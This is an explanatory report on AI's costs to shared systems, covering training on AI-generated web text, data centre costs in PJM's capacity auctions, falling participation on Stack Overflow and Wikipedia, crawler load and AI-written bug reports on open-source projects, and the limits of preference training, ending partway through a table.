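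The simulations exaggerate how fast the process would happen on the real web. Nobody else published anything while they ran, and in two of the three versions the model received its own articles automatically instead of having to find them through search. Druck and Smith also work at Graphite, the firm that produced the 50% count. Still, the process doesn't require a new training run, so a page could affect answers as soon as a search tool finds it. The problem should also be easier to fix than one in training data, because a search tool can drop a page immediately, while it is hard to remove a page's influence from a trained model.

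### Has any deployed model got worse?

None of these experiments tested a deployed model, so they do not show that AI text has made any model in public use worse. Racca and colleagues say the extent and inevitability of collapse are debated. Large developers will probably avoid the severe form, because they train on filtered text instead of the raw web and can keep old data, clean new data, or watermark their models' output to recognise it later.

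Developers also train on AI text deliberately, which doesn't contradict the theory. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to mathematics problems and a program confirms that 30 are correct. Training on those 30 adds information because the check has separated right answers from wrong ones. Unchecked text from the web lacks this information. Automated checks work well for mathematics and code, but a radiology report needs a doctor or a later diagnosis to confirm it.

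Models have also kept improving while the AI-generated share of the web has risen from almost nothing to perhaps a quarter. Any harm from this text has therefore been too small to outweigh all other progress, but better algorithms or more computing power could be hiding a smaller loss. Measuring that loss would require comparing these models with the same models trained on cleaner data.

A direct test would train three models in the same way on equal amounts of text from the 2026 web. The first would get the pages as they are, the second only pages that a good detector classifies as human-written, and the third pages with a known amount of AI text added. Researchers would then test the models on rare facts and unfamiliar human writing, where theory suggests the damage would appear first. A fourth model trained on pages from before 2022 would be a poor baseline on its own because it would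 lack information about later events.

Harm seems more likely in specialised models than in the largest chatbots. According to He and colleagues, 31.5% of US hospitals in a 2024 survey already used generative AI in clinical work, and the text it produces stays in patients' records. A hospital has far less data than the web, and future developers will struggle to remove AI-written notes if nobody labels them. In He and colleagues' experiments, producing more AI-written data did not prevent degradation, but mixing in real data and filtering for quality largely preserved variety.

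### Who pays if clean text becomes scarce?

Human text from before 2022 will remain available because Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008 and anyone can use it. But reliable human writing about developments since then, such as new laws, products and treatments, could become scarce, especially if people also contributed less to online communities.

A site owner who replaces a writer with AI saves the writer's fee but creates an externality, because everyone who later trains on the page must either detect the AI text or bear the harm of learning from it. Large developers can cope best, since they can buy licences, pay for detection and collect text from their own users. Universities and new companies rely more on public archives, and detection can be too expensive for researchers. Visokay and colleagues could afford to run the commercial detector on only a small part of their sample. A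 scarcity of human text could therefore strengthen the companies whose models wrote much of the AI text. Publishers with human writers might also gain, because their archives would be worth more.

Users would bear whatever harm developers could not remove or chose to pass on, partly through higher prices and partly through worse answers on subjects that few people write about and in languages where detectors miss most AI text. Users who got worse answers would find it hard to show a loss, because they would never see the answers that a model trained on cleaner data would have given.

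## How much of the strain on electricity grids is due to AI?

An independent monitor has estimated the cost of the strain that data centres put on one US electricity grid. PJM Interconnection runs this grid and its wholesale power markets, which serve about 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Federal rules require an outside monitor for these markets, and a company called Monitoring Analytics fills that role. Its estimates cover all data centres, so working out AI's share takes a further step.

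### How a capacity auction works

A grid needs enough power plants for the hottest afternoon or the coldest morning of the year, and some of them rarely run at other times. PJM therefore pays plant owners to be available, on top of what they earn from selling power. It buys this availability, called capacity, in a yearly auction that it normally holds three years ahead. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve margin, and accepts offers from the cheapest upwards until it has enough. Every accepted plant gets the same price, and customers pay for it through their electricity suppliers. (PJM actually uses a sloping demand curve, so it buys slightly less when capacity is expensive.)

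Suppose the owners of 95 units of capacity will accept $50 a unit, and the next 10 units cost $250 each. If homes and ordinary businesses need 90 units, the price is $50 and the total is $4,500. If data centres need another 10 units, the price rises to $250 for everyone and the total is $25,000. Data centres make up 10% of demand, but without them the total would be 82% lower. They pay only $2,500 of the total, while the other customers' bill rises from $4,500 to $22,500 although they need no more than before. Most of the extra money goes to plants that would have been available anyway.

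### The auction without data centres

Monitoring Analytics applies a but-for test to the real auction by removing data centre demand from the forecast and recalculating the result. It attributes the difference between the actual and recalculated total costs to data centres.

The July 2026 auction was for capacity for the year starting in June 2028. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) for that month, data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges, or 38%. Over four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%.

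| Year of delivery | Total charges | Due to data centres | Share | Data centre demand in the forecast | Part beyond existing demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7bn | $9.3bn | 64% | 7,927 MW | 4,654 MW |
| 2026/27 | $16.1bn | $7.3bn | 45% | 11,993 MW | 7,892 MW |
| 2027/28 | $16.4bn | $6.5bn | 40% | 17,071 MW | 13,018 MW |
| 2028/29 | $16.4bn | $6.3bn | 38% | 21,470 MW | 16,436 MW |

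Most of this cost comes from data centres that did not exist when PJM made its forecasts. Utility Dive reports that the monitor attributed about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 to these unbuilt data centres. Over the first three auctions, forecast data centre demand above existing levels cost $21.3 billion, out of $23.1 billion for all data centre demand.

The calculation assigns existing data centres only the remaining $0.3 billion for 2027/28 because it removes the unbuilt ones first, which leaves the auction less tight. Removing the existing ones first could give a quite different figure, so this result doesn't show that they cost almost nothing.

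Customers are therefore paying in advance for demand that may not arrive. PJM's forecasts have a mixed record so far. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, compares PJM's forecasts of large new loads for summer 2025 with actual demand. Demand was 14% above forecast in one zone and 12% above in the zone that includes Virginia's main cluster of data centres. It was 12% and 2% below forecast in two other zones, and in three more the forecast loads did not appear at all.

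### Does the estimate hold up?

The table shows that forecast data centre demand nearly tripled over the four auctions, yet the cost attributed to it fell by a third. The main reason is a price cap. After Pennsylvania's governor complained about the 2025/26 result, PJM agreed to keep the price between about $175 and $325 per megawatt per day, starting with the 2026/27 auction. Every auction since has hit the cap. More demand can't raise a price that is already at its maximum, so any further strain shows up as a capacity shortfall instead of higher charges.

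Without the limits, the 2027/28 auction would have cost $26.3 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Percentages that Lahvis and colleagues take from the same series of reruns imply that data centres would have accounted for about $19.5 billion of that, three times the official figure of $6.5 billion. The minimum price also reduces the official figure, because it raises the total in the rerun without data centres. The official figure is therefore a fair measure of what data centres added to the bill under the rules in force, but it understates how much pressure they put on supply.

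#### Causes that overlap

A second problem is that the monitor's estimates for different causes appear to overlap. According to Utility Dive, the monitor's first analysis of the 2025/26 auction attributed about $4.4 billion to a new PJM rule for rating how reliable each plant is. A later analysis attributed $9.3 billion of the same auction to data centres. Together, these estimates leave about $1 billion for everything else, less than half the total cost of the previous year's auction.

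Both estimates can still be correct. In the example above, suppose a stricter rating rule had cut the cheap capacity from 100 units to 95. Without the rule, PJM could buy all 100 units at $50, and the total would fall from $25,000 to $5,000. Without the data centres, it would fall to $4,500. Removing either cause cuts the bill by at least 80%, because the price jumps only when both are present. The Shapley value would attribute $10,500 of the increase to the data centres and $10,000 to the rule. Monitoring Analytics' $6.3 billion is what PJM's customers would save if data centre demand vanished and nothing else changed, not the share of the increase that such a division would assign to data centres.

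Plant closures and slow construction also overlap with data centre demand. Coal plants offered 3,541 MW less in the latest auction than in the one before, mainly because of planned closures, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). New and upgraded plants supplied only 525 MW, compared with the 2,668 MW that Power Magazine reports for two auctions earlier. High prices are supposed to bring in new plants but have not yet done so. Lahvis and colleagues cite a study in which new gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to go from application to connection agreement. Developers also face slow permits and a long wait for turbines.

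PJM blames the 2027/28 shortfall on a surge in data centre demand combined with "global supply chain friction". If developers could build a gas plant in two years, the same data centres would have raised prices much less. Monitoring Analytics, quoted in RTO Insider, answers that supply might have become tight eventually without data centres, but slowly enough for the market to respond. This seems right, and it makes data centres the main reason the crisis came when it did. Data centres also add to the worldwide turbine shortage, because developers are ordering turbines for gas plants to serve them. Rerunning the auction with the same plants and offers leaves out that effect.

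PJM has disputed some of the monitor's reruns. In its reply to the analysis of the rating rule, PJM (2024) argued that the monitor had ignored some of its own earlier recommendations, and that under a different set of rules the price would have reached the maximum everywhere. But PJM agrees that data centres are the main source of new demand. Its board attributed to them about 30 of the 32 GW of growth in peak demand it expected between 2024 and 2030.

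### How much of this is AI?

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) for August estimates that data centres accounted for $10.48, or 9%, of the $116.53 average cost of a megawatt-hour on the largest US grid from January to July 2026. That estimate covers data centres of every kind, not just those used for AI. Energy Connects attributed the whole rise in wholesale prices in early 2026 to AI in its headline "AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid", although the rise had several causes.

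The 9% is a minimum because it counts only the effect on capacity charges. Data centres also raise energy prices and transmission costs, but the monitor has not estimated either effect. In dollar terms, energy prices rose much more than capacity charges. In the first half of 2026, 35% of the rise in real-time energy prices came from fuel and similar costs. Another 45% came from penalty prices that apply when power flows exceed a transmission line's limit. This happened most often on 500-kilovolt lines, mainly during a January storm. Data centres probably contributed. On 26 May, flows exceeded the limits for several hours on lines in Data Center Alley, the cluster in northern Virginia. But PJM had often lowered the limits itself before the penalties applied, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 45% to demand.

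Data centres also store files, stream video, run company software and mine cryptocurrency. To estimate pollution damage, Muller assumed that AI accounts for 15% of data centres' energy use. Applying that share to the $6.3 billion would attribute a little under $1 billion to AI. But the 15% figure is for existing data centres, while most of the auction cost comes from new ones, which companies are building largely for AI.

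No public register shows what each planned data centre will do. In 2025 the International Energy Agency expected the specialised servers used mainly for AI to account for almost half of the worldwide growth in data centres' electricity use by 2030. Their share of cooling and other overheads would come on top of that. A reasonable assumption for PJM is therefore that AI accounts for 15% of existing data centre demand and between half and three quarters of new demand:

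- At half, AI's load is 0.15 × 5,034 MW + 0.5 × 16,436 MW, or about 9,000 MW.
- At three quarters, it is about 13,100 MW.

That is 42–61% of the data centre demand in the July 2026 forecast. Splitting the $6.3 billion in proportion to load attributes $2.6–3.8 billion to AI, or 16–23% of all capacity charges in that auction. The best available estimate is therefore about a fifth of the charges, but it could easily change once operators disclose what their sites are for. A rerun that removed only AI might give a different answer, because the remaining data centres might be enough to keep the price high.

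### Reserves and sudden disconnections

Because of the price cap, the shortage of capacity is now a better indicator of strain than the price. PJM aims to hold enough reserves that it would run short on only one day in ten years. For 2028/29 this requires a margin of 20% above peak demand, but the auction secured 14.4%. The auctions fell short of the requirement by 209 MW for 2026/27, 6,517 MW for 2027/28 and 6,831 MW for 2028/29. Such a shortage reduces reserves and raises the risk of blackouts, though PJM stresses that it does not necessarily lead to them.

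The latest forecast includes 16,436 MW of demand from data centres that do not yet exist, more than twice the shortfall. Without this demand, the plants that took part could have met the target. Removing only AI's demand would probably also have been enough, since even the lower estimate of it exceeds the shortfall. PJM projects that the shortfall could reach 50–60 GW over the next decade, but this depends on the same uncertain forecasts.

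Data centres can also endanger a grid by switching off. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada, reviewed an incident in northern Virginia in which about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid almost at once on 10 July 2024. A fault on a high-voltage line, and repeated automatic attempts to reconnect the line, caused six brief dips in voltage in less than a minute and a half. Data centres have equipment that protects their computers from such dips. Some of this equipment moves the site to backup power after three dips within a minute, and the site stays on backup power until somebody switches it back by hand.

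Losing that much demand leaves too much generation on the grid, so frequency and voltage rise. Operators brought both under control this time. NERC is concerned that grid planners, who have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, have not prepared for many large customers disconnecting at once. As data centres grow, the same kind of fault could remove far more than 1,500 MW of demand.

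This incident is weak evidence that AI in particular strains grids, because the cause was protective equipment that a data centre needs whether it trains models or stores photographs. AI training does add a difficulty. Thousands of chips start and stop work together, so a large site's demand can swing by tens or even hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Blame for a disconnection depends on which sites tripped and how their equipment was set, which grid operators can learn from recordings and from the sites' owners. Dividing the blame according to yearly electricity use would make little sense.

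NERC's 2025 long-term assessment put PJM among the regions at high risk of supply shortfalls within five years. It attributed the risk to fast growth in demand, largely from data centres, as well as plant retirements and delays in building replacements. This is closer to PJM's own diagnosis than to the claim that AI alone is responsible.

### Ireland had the problem first

Ireland shows how much strain data centres can cause without generative AI. Their share of the country's metered electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 18% in 2022 and 22% in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. Thirteen points of that 17-point increase came before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Most of the growth came from cloud computing for large technology companies.

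The Irish grid operator, EirGrid, responded by largely refusing new data centre connections around Dublin for several years. In December 2025 the energy regulator decided to allow new data centres to connect if they provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match their demand. PJM kept accepting new loads, so its shortage led to record prices, while part of Ireland's shortage appeared as a queue of companies waiting to connect. Comparing the two grids only by price would therefore miss much of the strain in Ireland.

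### Who pays?

Data centres pay capacity charges too, so Monitoring Analytics overstated the cost to existing customers when it described the $23 billion from the first three auctions as a cost that data centres imposed on them. If all 21,470 MW of data centre load in the latest forecast materialises and is charged $325 per megawatt per day, data centres will pay roughly $2.5 billion a year. That would leave other customers paying about $3.8 billion of the $6.3 billion. Other customers would pay more if fewer data centres arrived. Customers whose suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts are protected from the auction price.

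Much of the extra money customers pay is a transfer to plant owners, not a loss to society as a whole. In the 2026/27 auction, data centre demand raised total charges by 82% but the amount of capacity by only 0.7%, so customers mostly paid existing plant owners more for the same plants. The households paying these charges are still worse off. Lahvis and colleagues report that average electricity bills in New Jersey, where customers are fully exposed to PJM's prices, rose by roughly 17–20% in 2025, partly because of capacity charges.

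In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that they cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules. One auction sets the price for everyone, so a company that pays its own bill in full still raises the price for other customers.

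Regulators and PJM have changed several rules in response:

- In April 2026, federal regulators extended the price limits to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30. Pennsylvania's government estimates that the cap will save customers $45 billion over four auctions. PJM warns that a cap can also discourage investment in new plants.
- In July, PJM's board decided on a one-time purchase of about 6.8 GW from new plants, at prices fixed for 15 years. It planned to publish the results in December 2026. Data centres can reduce the amount needed by contracting directly with new plants or agreeing to cut their use.
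- PJM also proposed to let new large loads connect before there is enough capacity for them, on condition that they cut their use first when supply runs short.

Monitoring Analytics wants to separate new data centres from other customers more clearly than PJM does. Its *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) would take them out of the main auction. Each would have to sign a 15-year contract with a new plant, buy capacity in a separate auction for data centres, or accept power cuts. If a data centre never opened, it and the plant's owner would bear the loss. The monitor objects that PJM's plan leaves the final risk with other customers. The monitor has the better argument on this point, because households have no say in whether a data centre gets built and cannot insure themselves against the decision.

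Under PJM's plan, each zone pays for the new plants according to how much its forecast peak demand grows between 2026 and 2028. This roughly charges the places where the data centres are. But a zone also contains homes and shops, and states and local utilities decide whether to assign the cost to the new large loads. If they do not, PJM by default divides it among electricity suppliers by their share of peak demand, so households in fast-growing parts of Virginia or Ohio could still pay for plants needed by nearby data centres.

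## Is AI depleting the shared knowledge that people maintain online?

Shared knowledge can be depleted even though reading it, unlike drawing power from a grid, leaves no less for everyone else. People have to write it, correct it and keep it online. Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites and open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) depend on volunteers' time, visitors who become contributors, and server capacity, all of which can run short.

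Losing visitors harms a site gradually. Suppose a site gets a million visitors a year, 1 in 1,000 becomes a contributor, and contributors stay for three years. The site then has 3,000 contributors. If a fifth of the visitors start asking a chatbot instead, and they were as likely as anyone else to contribute, the site will have only 2,400 contributors after three years, leaving fewer people to keep the existing articles up to date.

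### Questions that programmers no longer post

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public, is the best-documented case. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives counts from the site's own database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 (ChatGPT released 30 November) | 1,336,266 |
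| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that this decline began long before generative AI, with the number of questions falling 39% between 2016 and 2022. The site could also be unwelcoming. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation.

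Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, there would have been about 820,000 questions in 2025 instead of 109,000. The earlier decline therefore can't explain most of the fall, but the projection doesn't identify the cause.

Difference-in-differences gives better evidence of causation by comparing the site with similar ones that the suspected cause barely affected. Suppose site A goes from 1,000 posts a week to 600 after a chatbot's release, while site B, whose users can't get the chatbot, goes from 500 to 450. B fell by 10%, so A would presumably have fallen to 900 without the chatbot. The estimated effect is the drop from 900 to 600, or 33%, instead of the 40% from a simple before-and-after comparison.

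The method assumes that both sites would have changed by the same percentage without the chatbot. If A would have fallen by 20% anyway, the true effect is only 25% (600 instead of 800). If the chatbot caused half of B's fall, the true effect is larger, about 37%.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, used this method on questions and answers posted from January 2022 to May 2023. They compared Stack Overflow with its Russian-language version and a Chinese equivalent, because ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. They added two mathematics sites because the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at advanced mathematics. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over six months, and the gap had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

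The result holds when the researchers leave out the Russian and Chinese sites or allow each site its own trend. They consider 25% a lower bound, since some users of the comparison sites probably switched to ChatGPT too. The evidence for a fall in questions alone is weaker, because the estimated 10% drop is not quite statistically significant.

A general loss of interest in programming is unlikely to explain Stack Overflow's decline. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no fall in posts to Reddit's programming communities, which they attributed to stronger social ties there. They also compared Stack Overflow's traffic with a weighted average of traffic to other popular websites, which had closely tracked it before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, visits to Stack Overflow fell about 12% below what this average predicted.

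Nobody can extend the main comparison to 2026. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard their comparison sites as no longer valid because good models are now available in Russia and China and can do advanced mathematics. The careful estimate therefore covers only the first six months, and the evidence for the near-total collapse since then is raw counts. AI is very probably the main cause of that collapse too, but some of it may have happened because experts have less reason to visit when there are fewer questions, and their absence gives everyone else less reason to ask.

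The kinds of question that disappeared also point to AI. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Questions also shifted from common topics, on which models had the most training text, to rare ones. The researchers found no such shift in topics between 2019 and 2022.

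These are shares of a shrinking total, so they do not show that people are asking more hard questions. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to fewer than 2,000 in December 2025.

Researchers agree less about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts used to ask questions were getting older on average, which suggests that newcomers were leaving. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time contributors fell only 8%, compared with about 22% for people who had posted between 1 and 100 times. Both findings could be right, since someone can open an account years before first posting.

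Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped users by what they did in the year before ChatGPT. After its release, people who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, but a smaller share of their answers were accepted by the person asking. People who had mostly answered wrote fewer answers. Some of this could have happened without AI, because people selected for asking almost exclusively in one year will tend to behave more typically the next. That doesn't explain why the former askers' answers also became more similar to ChatGPT's.

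### Readers who stop at the search page

Wikipedia gets most of its readers through search engines. In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results for users in the United States. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured the effect on Wikipedia's traffic by comparing about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, whose readers mostly live where Google had not yet introduced the summaries.

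Monthly search visits to the average English article fell 15.7%, from 4,222 to 3,559, while visits to the average German article fell 10.8%, from 624 to 557. Dividing the share of English traffic that remained by the German share (0.843 ÷ 0.892) gives 0.945, so the summaries cut English traffic by about 5.5%. A similar comparison with French gives 4.8%. Together these estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month.

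By this estimate, about two thirds of the English edition's decline would have happened without the summaries. AI may have caused some of that too, because readers in every language could switch to chatbots, and the comparison leaves out any effect that is equal in both editions. The estimate is also an average that includes many people who never saw a summary, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States.

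The 5% figure is plausible but not very secure. It holds only if any unrelated drift between English and German traffic after May was no more than 40% of the largest change in the gap during the previous five months. Sporting events and elections could cause a larger drift in a single summer. Other estimates are much higher. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites one of about 15%, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan get 16.5% when they compare English with Japanese, a less similar edition, over a shorter period.

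Losing readers matters for Wikipedia mainly if it leads to losing editors. Earlier research suggests that contributors care how many people read their work, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not measure editing. They cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that popular new articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles did. Its evidence of reduced editing was weaker. There is therefore good evidence that AI diverts readers from Wikipedia, but not yet much evidence that it drives away editors.

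### Crawlers and the cost of serving them

AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, also hosts Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million images, videos and other files (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that the bandwidth used to download such files had grown by 50% since January 2024, and that the foundation blamed crawlers gathering training data.

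Page counts understate the burden that bots place on Wikimedia's servers. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* attributes 35% of page views to bots but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, and the foundation keeps ready-made copies of these on servers near its readers. Crawlers request everything, including obscure pages that only the main data centre can supply. If the percentages are comparable, a bot's page view generates about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

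Crawlers also use some of the spare capacity that a site needs when a big story breaks. After the announcement of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, for example, readers rushed to the page while editors were constantly changing it.

This load is much easier to measure than questions that were never posted, because server logs record it, but the logs are less useful for identifying who is responsible. The 65% figure includes all bots, even search engine indexers and volunteers' maintenance tools, so it overestimates AI's share. A better estimate would need crawler operators to identify themselves and disclose what they are collecting.

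Small sites have less capacity to handle crawler traffic. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open-source projects are struggling with aggressive AI crawlers and that lawsuits are not a practical option for them. One such project is SourceHut, which stores code for other projects. Its founder, Drew DeVault, wrote in March 2025 that crawlers were causing dozens of brief outages a week, and that dealing with them took between a fifth and all of DeVault's working time.

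The Wikimedia Foundation responded in March 2026 with low limits on anonymous automated requests, and planned higher limits for users who identify themselves. It also sells high-volume access to companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, accept charging for heavy traffic to recover costs, but object to a few rich firms turning volunteers' work into proprietary models. Payment covers the server bill, but it doesn't replace readers who might have become editors, and SourceHut has little prospect of selling access to such companies.

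### Contributions that take longer to check than to write

AI can also harm a project by generating too many submissions for it to review. The program curl, which much other software uses to transfer data, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* describes seven reports arriving within sixteen hours in January 2026, and twenty since the start of that year. Those numbers are small, but somebody has to investigate each report because it may describe a dangerous flaw. Disproving a false report can take hours, even if it took only a minute to generate.

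The useful indicator is the share of reports that identify a real flaw. According to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, it was above 15% in earlier years and fell below 5% in 2025. Volunteers therefore went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than twenty.

Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open new accounts, and public ridicule only reduced the problem. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

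The payments alone can't explain the change, because curl had offered them since 2019. But no one can count AI-written reports when senders hide their use of AI, and curl has no comparison group. Researchers could create one by tracking the share of valid reports at many projects, with and without payments, before and after good chatbots became available.

Other projects have restricted who can contribute or what they can submit. The Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-assisted contributions in 2024, partly over concerns about quality and copyright, and the drawing software tldraw began automatically closing code contributions from outsiders in January 2026. In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because language models had made them so quick to write. Such rules save reviewers'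 time, but excluding outsiders also keeps out those who would have become regular contributors.

### Were the lost contributions worth having?

Stack Overflow seems to have lost more than repeats of questions it had already answered, which would matter little because its archive holds about 24 million questions. Duplicates made up only about 3% of posts, according to an estimate that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite, too few to explain even the early 15% fall. They also found no clear change in the votes that posts received, though one would expect a change if the worst posts had disappeared. The rough count of advanced questions also suggests that the loss went beyond repeats.

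A stronger argument is that the people who left are better off. A chatbot answers in seconds and never closes a question as unsuitable. This is surely a gain for most programmers, and a fall in traffic isn't evidence against that. But others lose out, because a private conversation adds nothing to the public archive. The next person with the same problem has to ask a chatbot too, and a new company can't use the exchange to train a model.

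The gain is less obvious for search summaries. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 users in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% without measurably improving how users rated their experience. The effect also varies between sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which commenting on Reddit increased after exposure to the summaries, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit.

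AI also helps the commons. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, and that Anthropic has offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. According to interviews cited by Kim and colleagues, experienced Wikipedia editors used AI to write about topics that were new to them, while newcomers had their AI-assisted edits rejected for breaking the site's guidelines. AI seems to help most when its users can already tell a good contribution from a bad one. Even then, the bottleneck remains, because a volunteer must still check and fix each real flaw.

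### How to tell whether the commons is in good health

How often and how quickly new problems get correct public answers is a more direct measure of depletion than question counts, page views or bandwidth. Those three can't settle the dispute, since each could get worse while the public still found everything it needed.

For programming, researchers could randomly sample error messages that first appeared in software released each year since 2018, and check what share had a correct explanation on the open web within 90 days. The sample has to come from the software because Stack Overflow's data omits problems that nobody posts. If the share was 80% for 2019 and is the same for 2026, the public could do without the questions that people no longer post. If it has fallen to 50%, with the largest drop on topics that programmers now take to chatbots, AI has probably depleted the archive.

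For Wikipedia, the equivalent is how long an article takes to reflect a change in the world, such as a new law, and how long errors remain. For open-source software, it is the time between a valid report and a fix. Wikipedia and most code hosts keep dated records of every change, so researchers can calculate baselines for the years before ChatGPT.

They would also need to record how many hours volunteers spend on each accepted contribution. A project can keep answering quickly for a year or two by exhausting the volunteers who run it, and its response times would look normal until they quit.

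## Why can training on single responses miss harm to shared systems?

Developers could prevent some of this damage at the source if they trained their models to avoid it. The usual way to shape a model's behaviour is preference training. Raters, who may be people or other AI models, look at a request with two possible responses and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer builds a reward model, a program that predicts how highly raters would score any response. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted scores. (Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the choices directly.)

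Training on single responses works for harms that a rater can find in the response itself, such as an insult or a wrong dose. Harm to a shared system often depends on how many other people got something similar, which the rater can't see. A rater who compares a tailored cover letter with a generic one will rightly prefer the tailored letter, because it is better for the worker who asked for it. That letter gets the same score whether it is the only one of its kind or one of a million. The loss on Freelancer.com showed up only across millions of bids.

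More careful raters would not solve this. Even if a developer told them that four in five users already get a metaphor comparing time to a river, and asked them to mark it down, their scores would reflect the mix of answers at that moment and would be out of date once training changed the mix. Raters' tastes can also change. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* uses the term "performative target shift" for when an AI system changes the preferences people later use to judge it. For example, someone who has read a chatbot's prose every day for a year may come to think that good writing sounds like the chatbot's.

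### Two answers with almost equal scores

Suppose a common request has two good answers, A and B. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters give A an average of 0.60 and B an average of 0.59. If p is the share of users who get A, the average score is 0.60p + 0.59(1 − p). The average is highest when p is 1, so a developer who maximises only this score gives everyone A.

The gap of 0.01 may be due to chance. If each score is the share of 1,000 raters who approved of the answer, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.02. B could easily score higher in a second round of rating, and then everyone would get B.

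Now suppose the developer subtracts a penalty for sameness, equal to 0.05 times the sum of the squared shares:

objective = 0.60p + 0.59(1 − p) − 0.05 × (p² + (1 − p)²)

The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two randomly chosen users got the same answer. It is 1 if everyone gets A and 0.5 if users split evenly. As p rises, the average score grows at a rate of 0.01 and the penalty at a rate of 0.05 × (4p − 2). These rates are equal at the best share, so 4p − 2 = 0.2 and p = 0.55.

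So 55% of users should get A and 45% should get B. This split lowers the average score only from 0.60 to 0.5955, but it cuts the chance that two users get the same answer from 100% to 50.5%.

The penalty doesn't force variety on every request. If B scored 0.50 or less, the gap would outweigh the penalty and everyone would still get A. This is the right result when A is correct and B is wrong, but it depends on raters noticing the error. If they miss it and score the two almost equally, 45% of users get the wrong answer under the penalty. A developer should therefore apply the penalty only to requests that have several good answers.

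### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

In practice developers rarely maximise the score alone. They usually subtract a different penalty, for drifting away from the model as it was before preference training, partly to stop the model exploiting flaws in the reward model. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions of the model assign to each response. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best policy in the two-answer example is:

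odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(0.01/β)

| Share of A in the starting model | Strong penalty (β = 0.1) | Weaker (β = 0.01) | Very weak (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 52% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 91% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Unless the drift penalty is very weak, it stops the model from giving everyone A. But it pulls the model towards its starting mix, even if that mix has little variety. If the starting model gave A to 90% of users, no drift penalty will bring that share below 90% while A has the higher score. With that start and β = 0.01, adding the 0.05 penalty for sameness would cut A's share from 96% to 63%.

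The starting model is also the wrong baseline for harm, because without a model people would have gotten answers from colleagues, books and many websites. A drift penalty could work perfectly and still leave users with much less variety than they had before they used a model.

### Which harms could training reach?

How much training could help depends on how responses lead to the harm, or whether they do at all.

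| How the harm arises | Examples | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Each response adds a little | Electricity for long tasks, false bug reports | A penalty on each response equal to the damage it adds |
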